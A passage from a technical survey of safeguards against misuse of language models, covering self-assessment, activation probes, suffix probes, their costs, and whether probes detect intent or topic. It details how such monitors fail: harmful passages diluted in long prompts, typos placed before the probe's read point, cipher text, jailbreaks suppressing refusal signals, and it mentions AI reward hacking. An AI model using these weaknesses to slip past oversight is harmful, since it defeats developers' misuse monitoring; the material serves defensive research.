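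The results for live blocking are consistent with this worry. According to AI寒武纪, using self-assessment to block requests reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. The article's explanation is different. It says attackers can learn from a block what triggered it and keep trying variations. Both explanations could be true, and the two percentages aren't enough to distinguish between them.

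Anthropic therefore uses the assessments after the fact. Each day the system groups flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. Requiring several flags also makes a 1% false positive rate tolerable, because an innocent account is less likely to collect that many in a day. If each flag blocked a conversation, one harmless conversation in a hundred would be blocked, which is far too many. The method has found misuse that other safeguards missed. In one review it identified more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

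This weakens one of the main arguments for probes, that they reuse computation the guarded model has already done while a text classifier has to start again. Self-assessment reuses that computation too, and it returns a category and a reason. Its reported overhead is under 2%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives for its production system built around a probe. Most of that 1% comes from the larger classifier behind the probe, and a probe alone needs far less computation than self-assessment. A probe also produces a score while the model is writing, whereas self-assessment begins only after the user has received the answer.

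## Probes that read the model's activations

To answer usefully, a language model has to interpret slang, follow code and connect the latest message to earlier ones. By the time it starts its answer, it has therefore done most of the interpretation that a safeguard needs. Anthropic compares the resulting activations to "gut intuitions" that a probe can read with almost no extra computation. If that is right, the safeguard doesn't need a second model that understands chemistry or malware. A probe with a few thousand weights may be enough to pick out the relevant information from the guarded model's activations.

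The clearest test of this idea involves ciphers. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained a probe on plain text in Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, and tested it on text in five ciphers that the model couldn't read. The probe did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 60%. (The AUROC is the chance that a random harmful exchange scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.) They then fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers without changing the probe, and the AUROC rose to as much as 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text. An attacker who wants a useful answer has to write something the model can understand, which gives the probe something to detect.

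An experiment by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also suggests that a model's earlier layers already compute most of what is needed to classify a prompt. They retrained part of a large Claude model to classify prompts and left the earlier layers unchanged. Retraining only the last layer worked nearly as well as retraining the whole model, and retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining just one.

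Unlike self-assessment, a probe can stop a dangerous answer partway through. Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal states. The cipher result supports this for attacks that disguise the text. It is weaker evidence about attackers who know about the probe and design prompts to lower its score, a case He and colleagues did not test.

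### Building a probe

The developer first needs labelled exchanges, and a few thousand can be enough. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training prompts for their Gemini probes: 1,928 attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. In later work on Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham and colleagues trained on about a quarter of their data because adding more did not improve the probe.

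A probe will learn vocabulary if its training examples are easy to sort by vocabulary. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, where they built a probe for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, but particular words made the two kinds too easy to tell apart. So they had GPT-4o invent situations and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous messages and used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove examples that could be identified by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

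The developer then runs the guarded model on the examples to get the activations. Storing them takes a lot of space. In the 46-layer example from earlier, with two bytes per number, a 1,000-token exchange takes about 8 megabytes for one layer and 377 megabytes for all of them. Kramár and colleagues use one layer and save its activations to disk, so they can try new probe designs without running Gemini again. Cunningham and colleagues use every layer. They found that moving so much data took longer than recomputing it, so they run the model during training and fit several probes at once to the activations it produces.

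Very long prompts are a problem even when a probe reads only one layer, because the activations for a million tokens would take about 8 gigabytes. Using long prompts made training 22 times as expensive for Kramár and colleagues, so they looked for probe designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

#### Which layers to use

Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B by testing candidates on held-out data. Using a single layer keeps training simple, but the best evidence favours using all of them. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, setting each probe's threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary conversations would be refused. About 1.4% of attacks got a harmful answer without triggering the probe that used all layers, and every probe that used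 fewer layers did worse.

These attacks were old and aimed at other safeguards, so the 1.4% is useful for comparing designs but not for predicting how well the probe would resist a direct attack. The comparison also covers only linear probes. A more complex probe might extract more information from a single layer, and Kramár and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation.

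Developers also have to choose where within a layer to probe. A layer usually has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The layer adds both outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Most researchers probe the residual stream, but He and colleagues got better results by probing the outputs of the individual steps. For chemical weapons, probes on the feed-forward outputs scored 6.6 to 12 percentage points higher than probes on the residual stream in three models, on a version of the AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. For biological weapons, the gains were smaller, and attention outputs were best in two of the three models. Developers probably have to test which output works best for each model and type of misuse.

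#### Training and setting the threshold

The result of training depends somewhat on the probe's random starting weights, especially for more complex probes, so Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Choosing a better design helped far more than choosing a better starting point.

The developer sets the threshold last, using examples that the probe did not train on. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, for this. Each design needs its own threshold because different ways of combining token scores produce final scores on different scales.

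### Turning many scores into one decision

A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives the probe 1,000 scores to combine, and the simplest way is to average them. If z₁ to zₙ are the weighted sums for the n tokens, then

mean score = sigmoid((z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n)

In a linear probe, averaging the weighted sums across tokens gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of the average activation. The developer can therefore average the activations from each training exchange into one list of numbers, which makes training fast and still uses every token. However, a short harmful passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt.

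Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a ten-token request for malware. The probe scores those ten tokens 0.9 each and the other 990 tokens 0.05 each. The average score is (10 × 0.9 + 990 × 0.05) / 1,000, or about 0.06. Averaging the probe's raw outputs before applying the sigmoid gives about 0.05. Both results are almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score gives 0.9, but a harmless prompt with one stray token at 0.9 would get the same result.

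#### The exponential moving average

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues dealt with this by training the probe on averages but using a moving average when they ran it. If sₜ is the score of token t, then

Eₜ = α · sₜ + (1 − α) · Eₜ₋₁

E starts at 0, and the final score is its highest value. The number α sets how much the newest token counts, and was set to 0.5. In the example, E stays near 0.05 until the harmful passage begins, then rises to 0.48, 0.69, 0.79 and eventually about 0.90. A single stray token raises E to 0.48, and then E falls again.

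| Method | Ten-token passage | One stray token | With a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.05 | Misses the passage |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | Flags both |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.48 | Flags only the passage |

This gives little protection against stray tokens, because two in a row would raise the average to 0.69 and trigger a flag. He et al. use a weight of 0.1, which smooths much more. With the scores in this example, their average would reach 0.6 only on the tenth harmful token, so it would miss a nine-token passage. The developer has to choose between reacting quickly and ignoring noise.

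#### The maximum of rolling means

McKenzie and colleagues brought a similar method to probing. It averages the scores within a fixed-length window, slides the window along the text and takes the highest average. A window of ten tokens gives 0.90 for the harmful passage and 0.14 for the stray token, a wider gap than the moving average gives. But a window of 40 tokens, the length they used, gives only 0.26 for the passage because the average includes 30 harmless tokens. The method works best when the window is no longer than the passages it needs to catch.

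They compared this method with five others. The mean and two kinds of weighted average performed best. A probe that read only the last token consistently did poorly, and the methods based on a maximum did well mainly on one set of medical conversations. The averages probably did better because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. This ranking may not hold for misuse, because an attacker may need only one request in a long and otherwise innocent prompt.

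#### Attention probes

An attention probe learns which tokens should count. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, giving a shorter list yⱼ for token j. The probe then computes

score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) · (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here v is a list of learned weights that measures how harmful the token looks, and q is a second list that determines how much the token counts. Each pair of q and v is called a head. A probe can have several heads, which may respond to different signs of misuse, and it adds up their results.

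In the example of the ten-token passage, if q·y is 6 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the others, each harmful token counts about 403 times as much as a harmless one. The weighted average is then 0.73, which is above a threshold of 0.6. But in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same passage gives an average of only 0.08, because the many harmless tokens together outweigh it. An attention probe can therefore miss a harmful passage in a long prompt even when it correctly identifies the tokens that matter. In the Gemini tests, an attention probe trained on short prompts missed most of the attacks hidden in long ones.

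An attention probe doesn't need to go back over the text for each new token. Kramár and colleagues show that it can update its average A like this:

new A = old A + β · (v·y − old A)

β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. The result is a moving average whose weight depends on the token, unlike the fixed α above. For each head, the system only needs to store the current average and the total weight.

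#### MultiMax and rolling attention

To stop long prompts from diluting the signal, Kramár and colleagues developed MultiMax, which replaces each head's average with a maximum:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The index h runs over the heads. Each head contributes the value of its highest-scoring token, and adding harmless text can't reduce that value.

When a probe scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token, adding harmless text can raise the score and cause a false flag. Suppose each harmless token has a one in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of a false flag, while a prompt of a million tokens is almost certain to get one. Real tokens are not independent, but some of the designs that used a maximum flagged many of the longest harmless prompts in the Gemini tests.

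Kramár and colleagues therefore combined attention with rolling means. For each window of ten tokens, the probe computes an attention-weighted average, and the final score is the highest of these averages. In a window ending at token t, the average is

v̄ₜ = Σ aⱼ · (v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the attention weight of token j and both sums cover only the tokens in the window. Harmless text outside the window can't dilute a harmful passage, and a stray token has to outweigh its neighbours to raise a flag. They chose this design for most of their further experiments. An automated search that started from an attention probe also arrived at designs that use a maximum.

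### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Combining scores is harder when the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, because the training label covers the whole exchange, even if the exchange begins harmlessly. The first output classifiers had the same difficulty.

Two answers might begin with the same paragraph on the history of pesticides, after which one discusses agricultural policy (label 0) and the other explains how to make a nerve agent (label 1). If training applies the label equally to every token, the probe is trained to score the shared paragraph as both 0 and 1. The best it can do is score it 0.5, although the paragraph is harmless. A probe trained this way would score ordinary openings too high, and the system might stop answers that would never have become harmful.

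Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The first is to average the weighted sums over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A single high-scoring token then has little effect, and the probe has to find signs of harm across neighbouring tokens. The second change is a softmax-weighted loss, which gives some positions in the text more influence on training than others:

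weight wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ · cross-entropy(label, sigmoid(z̄ₜ))

The number τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Positions with low scores get almost no weight. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty if the answer later becomes harmful.

A text with only three positions shows the effect. Suppose that the smoothed sums are −4 and −4 for the opening and 3 for the end:

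| True label | Ordinary average of the penalties | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's low score for the opening and high score for the end are what the developer wants. The weighted loss is then close to zero, but the ordinary average still penalises the probe heavily for the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a serious mistake, because one flag is enough to stop the answer. The weighted loss penalises this mistake heavily, while the ordinary average dilutes it with two correct scores.

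Giving every position a low score doesn't avoid the penalty, because the weights always add up to 1. If a harmful exchange scores low throughout, the loss is still large, and most of it falls on the highest-scoring positions. The weight depends on a sum's sign as well as its size. This matters because a loss that gave more weight to every confident score would again penalize the probe for correctly judging the opening harmless.

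This differs from the similarly named softmax probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested. Their probe uses the weights to combine the token scores into one score for the whole text. Cunningham and colleagues use the weights only in training, to combine the penalties, and the finished probe still gives a separate score at each token. When the probe runs, they replace the sliding window with an exponential moving average because it stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores. They did not try training with the moving average.

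#### Which parts of the method matter

Cunningham and colleagues removed parts of the method and repeated the test on the 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. The probe with neither smoothing nor the weighted loss let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both was best. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse. The blended loss from the first Constitutional Classifiers did worse than the weighted loss.

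These results support the explanation above, but they come from one type of misuse and one set of old attacks. The test may also understate how often attacks succeed, because it counts an attack as stopped if the probe flags it at any point in the answer, even if the user has already received something useful.

He and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, later found that this kind of probe still relied too much on a few high-scoring tokens and could flag harmless conversations full of biological terms. They train their version on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, so in principle a high score requires evidence from several parts of the text. For harmless exchanges, they also penalize wide variation in the scores of suspicious windows, to discourage isolated spikes. They omit this penalty for harmful exchanges, where the evidence may be in separate places, such as a request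 at the start and a detailed answer much later.

Both changes helped in tests on chemical weapons. The figures are percentages on the AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates:

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window with softmax-weighted loss | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Average of the eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| The same, with the penalty on harmless exchanges | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

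The improvement appears in all three models, though on Llama it is about the same size as the variation between training runs. Requiring eight windows is also a weaker condition than it seems, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token raises 16 windows at once, more than the eight required. Some of the benefit may instead come from training on more of the text. He and colleagues report that long professional conversations full of technical terms still cause errors.

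### Suffix probes

A suffix probe uses a single activation, so it has no scores to combine. The system adds a short question after the text, such as whether the text contains harmful biological information, and the probe reads the activation at the end of the question. To process the question, the guarded model has to bring together relevant information from the whole text. The probe also reads at the same point in the same sentence every time, which makes the activations easier to compare. In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, suffix probes and moving-average probes performed about equally well, and both did better than taking the mean.

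In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI asked a version of GPT-4o whether a passage contained, for example, violence or harassment. Their probe read only the activation just before the model's yes or no answer. Adding the question made the probe more accurate, especially when they had few training examples or tested it on a different kind of text. With enough training data, the probe also did better than the model's own answer.

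The question can come before the passage, after it or both. Putting it only at the end reduces computation for a developer who monitors several kinds of harm, because the system can process the passage once and reuse the result for each question. If the question comes first, the system has to process the whole passage again for each kind of harm.

Tillman and Mossing also tested a method that leaves the text unchanged and uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active. Each number ideally represents one recognisable feature. Their autoencoder had about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token. They took each feature's highest value across the text and trained a linear probe on the results, which worked better than probing the activations directly. They recommend this method when the system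 lacks the resources to process an added question. However, the developer must first train the autoencoder, and Tillman and Mossing describe earlier evidence on the value of sparse autoencoders as mixed.

#### Why typing errors matter

A weakness of reading a single activation is that a typo can change it substantially. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that one mistyped letter rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average in three small models. For comparison, the activations at the end of two different prompts were about 35 degrees apart in Llama 3.1 8B. About ten tokens after the typo, the effect is less than 15% of its original size.

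A typing error therefore matters most when it falls just before the point where the probe reads. About three small errors near the end of a message lowered the share of malicious prompts caught by a linear probe on the last token from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same position didn't help. Probes that combined scores from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point, since most of the activations were unaffected.

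Probes had more trouble with errors spread throughout the message. When David and colleagues mistyped every second word, attention and MultiMax probes lost about 4 points, while a neural-network probe that averaged over all tokens lost almost 17. Averaging gives damaged tokens as much weight as any others, while attention and MultiMax probes can give them less.

A suffix helps because it moves the point where the probe reads away from the user's text. David and colleagues add about 30 tokens after the message, let the probe read the last one, and then restore the KV cache to its earlier state so that the suffix doesn't affect the model's answer. With the suffix, typing errors near the end of the message reduced detection by only 0.6 points. Training the original probe on messages with typing errors instead left a loss of 3.7 points.

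#### What the suffix should say

The suffix in that experiment was generic and didn't ask about harm. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested whether the wording makes a difference. They used 13 public datasets of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat, and always tested the probe on a dataset it had not trained on. The table shows how many percentage points each suffix added to the AUROC:

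| Suffix | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify the message by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| An instruction to classify it as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

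The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real question. David and Fomin conclude that the gain comes from asking the model to classify, whatever the classes are. The length result on Llama doesn't fit this explanation well, because that suffix also asked for a classification but made the probe worse.

Their explanation is that the suffix makes malicious prompts from different sources produce more similar activations. On Gemma, adding the suffix raised the AUROC of a probe trained on some sources and tested on another from 0.74 to 0.93. But the probe on Llama already scored 0.93 on this measure without a suffix and still gained almost four points in the main test, so something else is probably contributing there.

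A suffix that asks the real question, naming the malicious and benign classes, seems the better choice for detecting misuse. It improved detection at a false positive rate of 1%, although David and Fomin caution that this measurement is noisy. In 110 of the 120 combinations they tried, a suffix also helped probes that combine scores from many tokens, so a developer can use both methods.

Suffix probes are less convenient than ordinary probes for checking an answer as the model writes it. An ordinary probe gets a score from every token the model produces, while a suffix probe would require the system to add the question, read the activation and restore the cache for each new score. A suffix probe is easier to use once, between the prompt and the answer.

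## What each safeguard costs to run

A suffix probe makes the guarded model process an extra question with every message the probe checks, while an ordinary linear probe adds no tokens and very little computation.

### Counting the operations

For each token, a linear probe needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every number it reads. A probe that reads every layer therefore needs

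operations per token = 2 × layers × width

where the width is the length of one activation. A separate classifier needs about two operations for each of its weights, so one with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token. The guarded model in the 46-layer example from Cunningham and colleagues, with its width of 4,096, is meant to be Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion weights, and the classifier is the 4-billion version of the same model. The probe then needs about 377,000 operations per token, and the classifier needs about 21,000 times as many.

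Those dimensions don't match the model that Google released, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With the right numbers, the probe needs about 667,000 operations and the ratio falls to about 12,000. The probe is still so much cheaper that the correction makes no practical difference. The guarded model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the extra work compares as follows:

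| Safeguard | Extra operations per token | Share of the guarded model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 11,000 | 0.00002% |
| Linear probe on all 62 layers | 667,000 | 0.0012% |
| Separate classifier, 4 billion weights | 8 billion | 15% |
| Separate classifier as large as the guarded model | 54 billion | 100% |

The figures for the language models leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the conversation, so the gap between probe and classifier is even wider in long conversations. The 15% is consistent with Anthropic's experience using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

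Developers don't publish how much of their training compute they use to teach models to refuse, but for a popular model the amount per exchange is probably very small.

### How accurate a cheap probe is

A safeguard's low running cost matters only if it catches enough misuse. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training probes and separate classifiers of several sizes to detect requests about biological weapons, using the same 70,000 or so synthetic prompts for all of them. They studied only classifiers that take the prompt as input. Such a classifier processes the same text as the guarded model, so it can reuse the model's computation. Prompts also account for most of the tokens a service processes.

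About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways, including some that did not appear in the training data. The other 2,500 came from red-teamers who had used them to get harmful answers out of a Claude model. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, which contains many harmless prompts that look harmful, so false positive rates should be higher in this test than on ordinary traffic.

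The researchers scored each method by its log-space AUROC. An ordinary AUROC gives most of its weight to false positive rates that no developer would accept. The log-space version covers only rates from 0.1% to 10%, and it weights the range from 0.1% to 1% as heavily as the range from 1% to 10%. Suppose a classifier catches 50% of attacks at false positive rates from 0.1% to 1%, and 90% at rates from 1% to 10%. Its average on the log scale is 70%. An ordinary average over the same rates would be 86%, which would overstate the classifier's performance in the lower range, where it matters most.

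The table lists the methods from most to least accurate. The costs are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential.

| Method | Illustrative cost, as a share of running the guarded model |
|---|---|
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% |
| Large separate classifier | 25% |
| Medium separate classifier | 9% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% |
| Suffix probe (about level with the moving-average probe) | 3% |
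| Small separate classifier | 2% |
| Very small separate classifier | 0.6% |
| Mean probe | 0.1% |

The best probes did slightly better than a classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the guarded model. The suffix probe uses more compute than that classifier, at 3%. The moving-average probe uses far less. The 0.1% figure for it is probably too high, since the calculation for Gemma gives about 0.001% even when the probe reads every layer.

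Retraining the last layer adds only one layer of computation, because the retrained layer branches off from the guarded model just before the end. This method still slightly outperformed a classifier that needs about six times as much computation. On prompts like the ones it had trained on, its errors were about as large as those of much smaller classifiers, and it did better than them only on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers think it generalises better because it builds on a larger model.

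The comparison may be a little unfair to the separate classifiers. The researchers point out that a developer could train small models on much more data or train them to copy a larger one, and either might change the result. Also, the red-teamers were attacking other safeguards and didn't know about these probes.

By 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had a better training method and a probe that read activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe let through slightly more old jailbreaks than a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but fewer than a classifier a third the size of the Haiku one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

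### Where "a million times cheaper" comes from

McKenzie and colleagues put the compute saving much higher, at about a million times. Most of the difference comes from what they compared. Their probe reads one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, which has a width of 8,192, so the simplest version needs about 16,000 operations per token. A monitor with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. The attention probe they preferred needs roughly twice as many operations as the simplest version. A probe that reads all the layers of a model loses most of this advantage but still needs very little compute.

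Their study is useful mainly because its test data are very different from its training data. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, but most of the roughly 6,500 test examples came from people. These include medical notes, messages about mental health and red-teaming prompts, and only one of the six test sets, on the use of software tools, is synthetic. GPT-4o also labelled the test examples as high-stakes or low-stakes, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. A probe could therefore score well by learning GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although people who checked a sample of the labels mostly agreed with them.

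The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion weights. Monitors with 27 and 70 billion weights did better. The gap was clearer at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to be used alone when a false positive directly affects a user. The probes did much better at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which a developer can accept only if a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

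These monitors also used about as little compute as such monitors can. Many would have refused to discuss the test examples, so the researchers compared the probabilities the monitor assigned to two ready-made verdicts instead of asking for a written answer. A monitor that reasons before it answers would use more compute and might well be more accurate. The study is also only indirect evidence of how well a probe would catch attackers, because high-stakes conversations aren't necessarily misuse. For example, a frightened patient's question is high-stakes but innocent.

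### The price in dollars

The number of operations is an imperfect guide to what a developer pays. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argues that using a second language model to monitor AI agents is too slow and expensive at scale. (Reward hacking is cheating at a task to get a better score.) In October 2026 the company said that monitoring one open model costs about $185 per million exchanges with a probe and about $200,000 with a language model doing the same job.

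This claim comes from a vendor that sells this kind of product. The ratio of about 1,100 is lower than we would expect from counting operations, which is plausible if the $185 includes some of the cost of serving the probe. The $200,000 looks high. It comes to 20 cents per exchange, which at, say, $2 per million tokens would pay for a judge to read 100,000 tokens, about five times the length of the average prompt in the Claude.ai traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled. The vendor probably assumed either very long exchanges or an expensive judge. But even a judge at a tenth of the price would cost about a hundred times as much as the probe.

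### Delay

Users also notice the delay a safeguard adds. When a safeguard checks only the prompt, a small separate classifier need not add any delay, because it can run on other hardware while the guarded model reads the prompt. A suffix probe or a retrained last layer may add a short delay, because the guarded model must process the added question before the safeguard can give a verdict.

Probes have a clearer advantage while the model is writing its answer. A probe scores the text during the same forward pass that produces the next token. A separate classifier can't start on a token until the token exists, so it is always at least one forward pass behind. It falls further behind if it checks the answer in batches, as the exchange classifier does. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the classifier checks them 25 at a time, the server has to either hold back each half-second of text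 until the classifier has checked it or show the user up to 25 unchecked tokens. Self-assessment runs only after the whole answer is written.

### Why it helps to be cheap

A developer who can't afford to check everything has to check a sample, and a sample misses most of the misuse. If 100 exchanges in a day's traffic are harmful and the safeguard checks one exchange in 20, it will check only about five of the harmful ones, however accurate it is. With a probe, the developer can afford to check every exchange from beginning to end.

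The developer can also run several probes at once, for example one each for malware, chemical weapons and fraud. Ten probes that each read every layer of Gemma 3 27B would add about 0.012% to the model's compute. Ten separate classifiers with 4 billion weights each would add about 150%, although a developer would probably train one classifier to cover several kinds of misuse. False alarms, rather than compute, limit how many probes a developer can run. If each of ten probes flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and they all flag different ones, together they flag 1%.

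The money a developer saves can also pay for a better second check of whatever the probe flags.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The figures above apply only while the guarded model is running, because they assume that its activations already exist. Saved transcripts contain only text, so applying a new probe to them means running the guarded model over all of them again. In the Gemma example, this takes almost seven times as much computation as running the 4-billion-parameter classifier, so the classifier would be cheaper for searching old records. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. At the company's October prices, checking that many exchanges would cost about $96 million with a language model and $89,000 with a probe, but the probe figure does not include rerunning the guarded model.

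Before training a probe, a developer has to decide what it should detect and produce labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues call this a substantial effort, and warn that a developer who overlooks a type of risk will have no probe for it. A trained classifier needs the same kind of data, so this work is a disadvantage only compared with a prompted classifier, which can start from written instructions. Probes may need less data than a trained classifier, as the Sonnet 4 probe did, although that probe learned to match scores that a large classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 had given the examples. Anthropic's researchers found that ordinary labels worked about as well, so a developer could skip the scoring step.

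McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on synthetic data and trained it further on real examples from the same sources as the test sets. Just 32 examples improved it, and with enough of them it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. They did not give the fine-tuned monitors the same extra examples, so it isn't clear whether the probe or those monitors would have gained more.

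Storage depends on how much activation data the developer keeps. *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by Goodfire, reports that one layer's activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model, took up about 33 terabytes after compression for 3 billion tokens of text. Goodfire used them to train a sparse autoencoder, which needs far more data than a probe. At the same rate, 70,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 770 gigabytes, or less than one gigabyte if the developer saves only the average activation for each prompt.

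The probe also needs software to read the activations while the model is serving customers. A large model usually runs on several chips, each of which holds part of it. A linear probe suits this setup because each chip can compute its part of the weighted sum and pass on a single number. Somebody still has to build the probe into the serving system and maintain it. Cunningham and colleagues list three core contributors to developing their probes and 14 people who worked on infrastructure for the probes and classifiers.

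Developers need a new probe for each new model. They can reuse the labelled text, but they have to repeat the rest of the work. Fitting the probe's weights is quick compared with testing it, and red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production system. Developers also have to repeat refusal training for each model. They can keep a separate classifier unchanged, although a careful developer would test it again with the new model.

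Because nearly all of these costs are fixed, they matter less the more traffic a service has. Suppose a probe costs $500,000 to build and test, and replaces a judge that costs 20 cents per exchange. The probe pays for itself after 2.5 million exchanges, which a large AI company might handle in hours. If the judge costs 2 cents per exchange, it takes 25 million, and a small company hosting an open model may switch to a newer model before handling that many.

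## Whether probes detect intent or only topic

A probe that takes little compute can check every exchange, but the developer also needs to know what a high score means. Suppose a company publishes a fix for a flaw in its web server. Defenders and attackers will both ask language models about the flaw, and a misuse probe may give both groups' questions high scores. A high score could mean that the topic is dangerous, that a full answer would help someone do harm, that this user wants to do harm, or only that the model is likely to refuse.

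In many training sets these four go together. The harmful prompts concern dangerous subjects, ask for harmful content, seem to come from people with bad purposes and usually get refused, while the harmless prompts are about recipes and holidays. A probe could learn any of the four from such data and get a near-perfect test score. Requests that pull them apart are more informative:

| Request about the flaw | Dangerous topic | Harmful content | Harmful purpose | Model refuses |
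|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defender asks how to install the fix | Yes | No | No | No |
| An attacker asks which versions have the flaw | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An attacker asks for code that exploits it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A tester hired by the server's owner asks for the same code in the same words | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| An attacker gets the code with a jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

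The cipher experiment by He and colleagues showed that a probe works only when the model understands the text. It doesn't show whether the probe detects intent or only the topic, because a probe that detected only the topic would have given the same result.

### Harm and refusal

A probe that only predicted refusals would be of little use as a safeguard, because its score would drop whenever a jailbreak worked. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They used harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused, because these cases allow the two to be told apart.

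Zhao and colleagues found that a chat model's activations grouped differently depending on the token. The model's input ends with a few formatting tokens that follow the user's message. At the last token of the message, activations grouped by harm, so harmful requests that the model accepted had activations similar to those of harmful requests it refused. At the last formatting token, activations grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

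Zhao and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the model may have accepted some harmful requests because it misjudged them, in which case both positions might reflect its estimate of harm. To check, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests and altered the activations while the model ran. Pushing the activations in the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests changed the model's answer from no to yes. Pushing them in the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests without the added question.

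This is good evidence that harm and refusal are separate signals in the models they tested, so a probe can detect a harmful request that the model is about to answer. They also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal in place. However, *HARC* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method that ties the two signals together, reports that jailbreaks can suppress both. Zhao and colleagues also report that the harm direction may vary more between risk categories than the refusal direction does. A probe trained on malware may therefore do worse on chemical weapons than its test scores suggest.

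### One direction in twelve models

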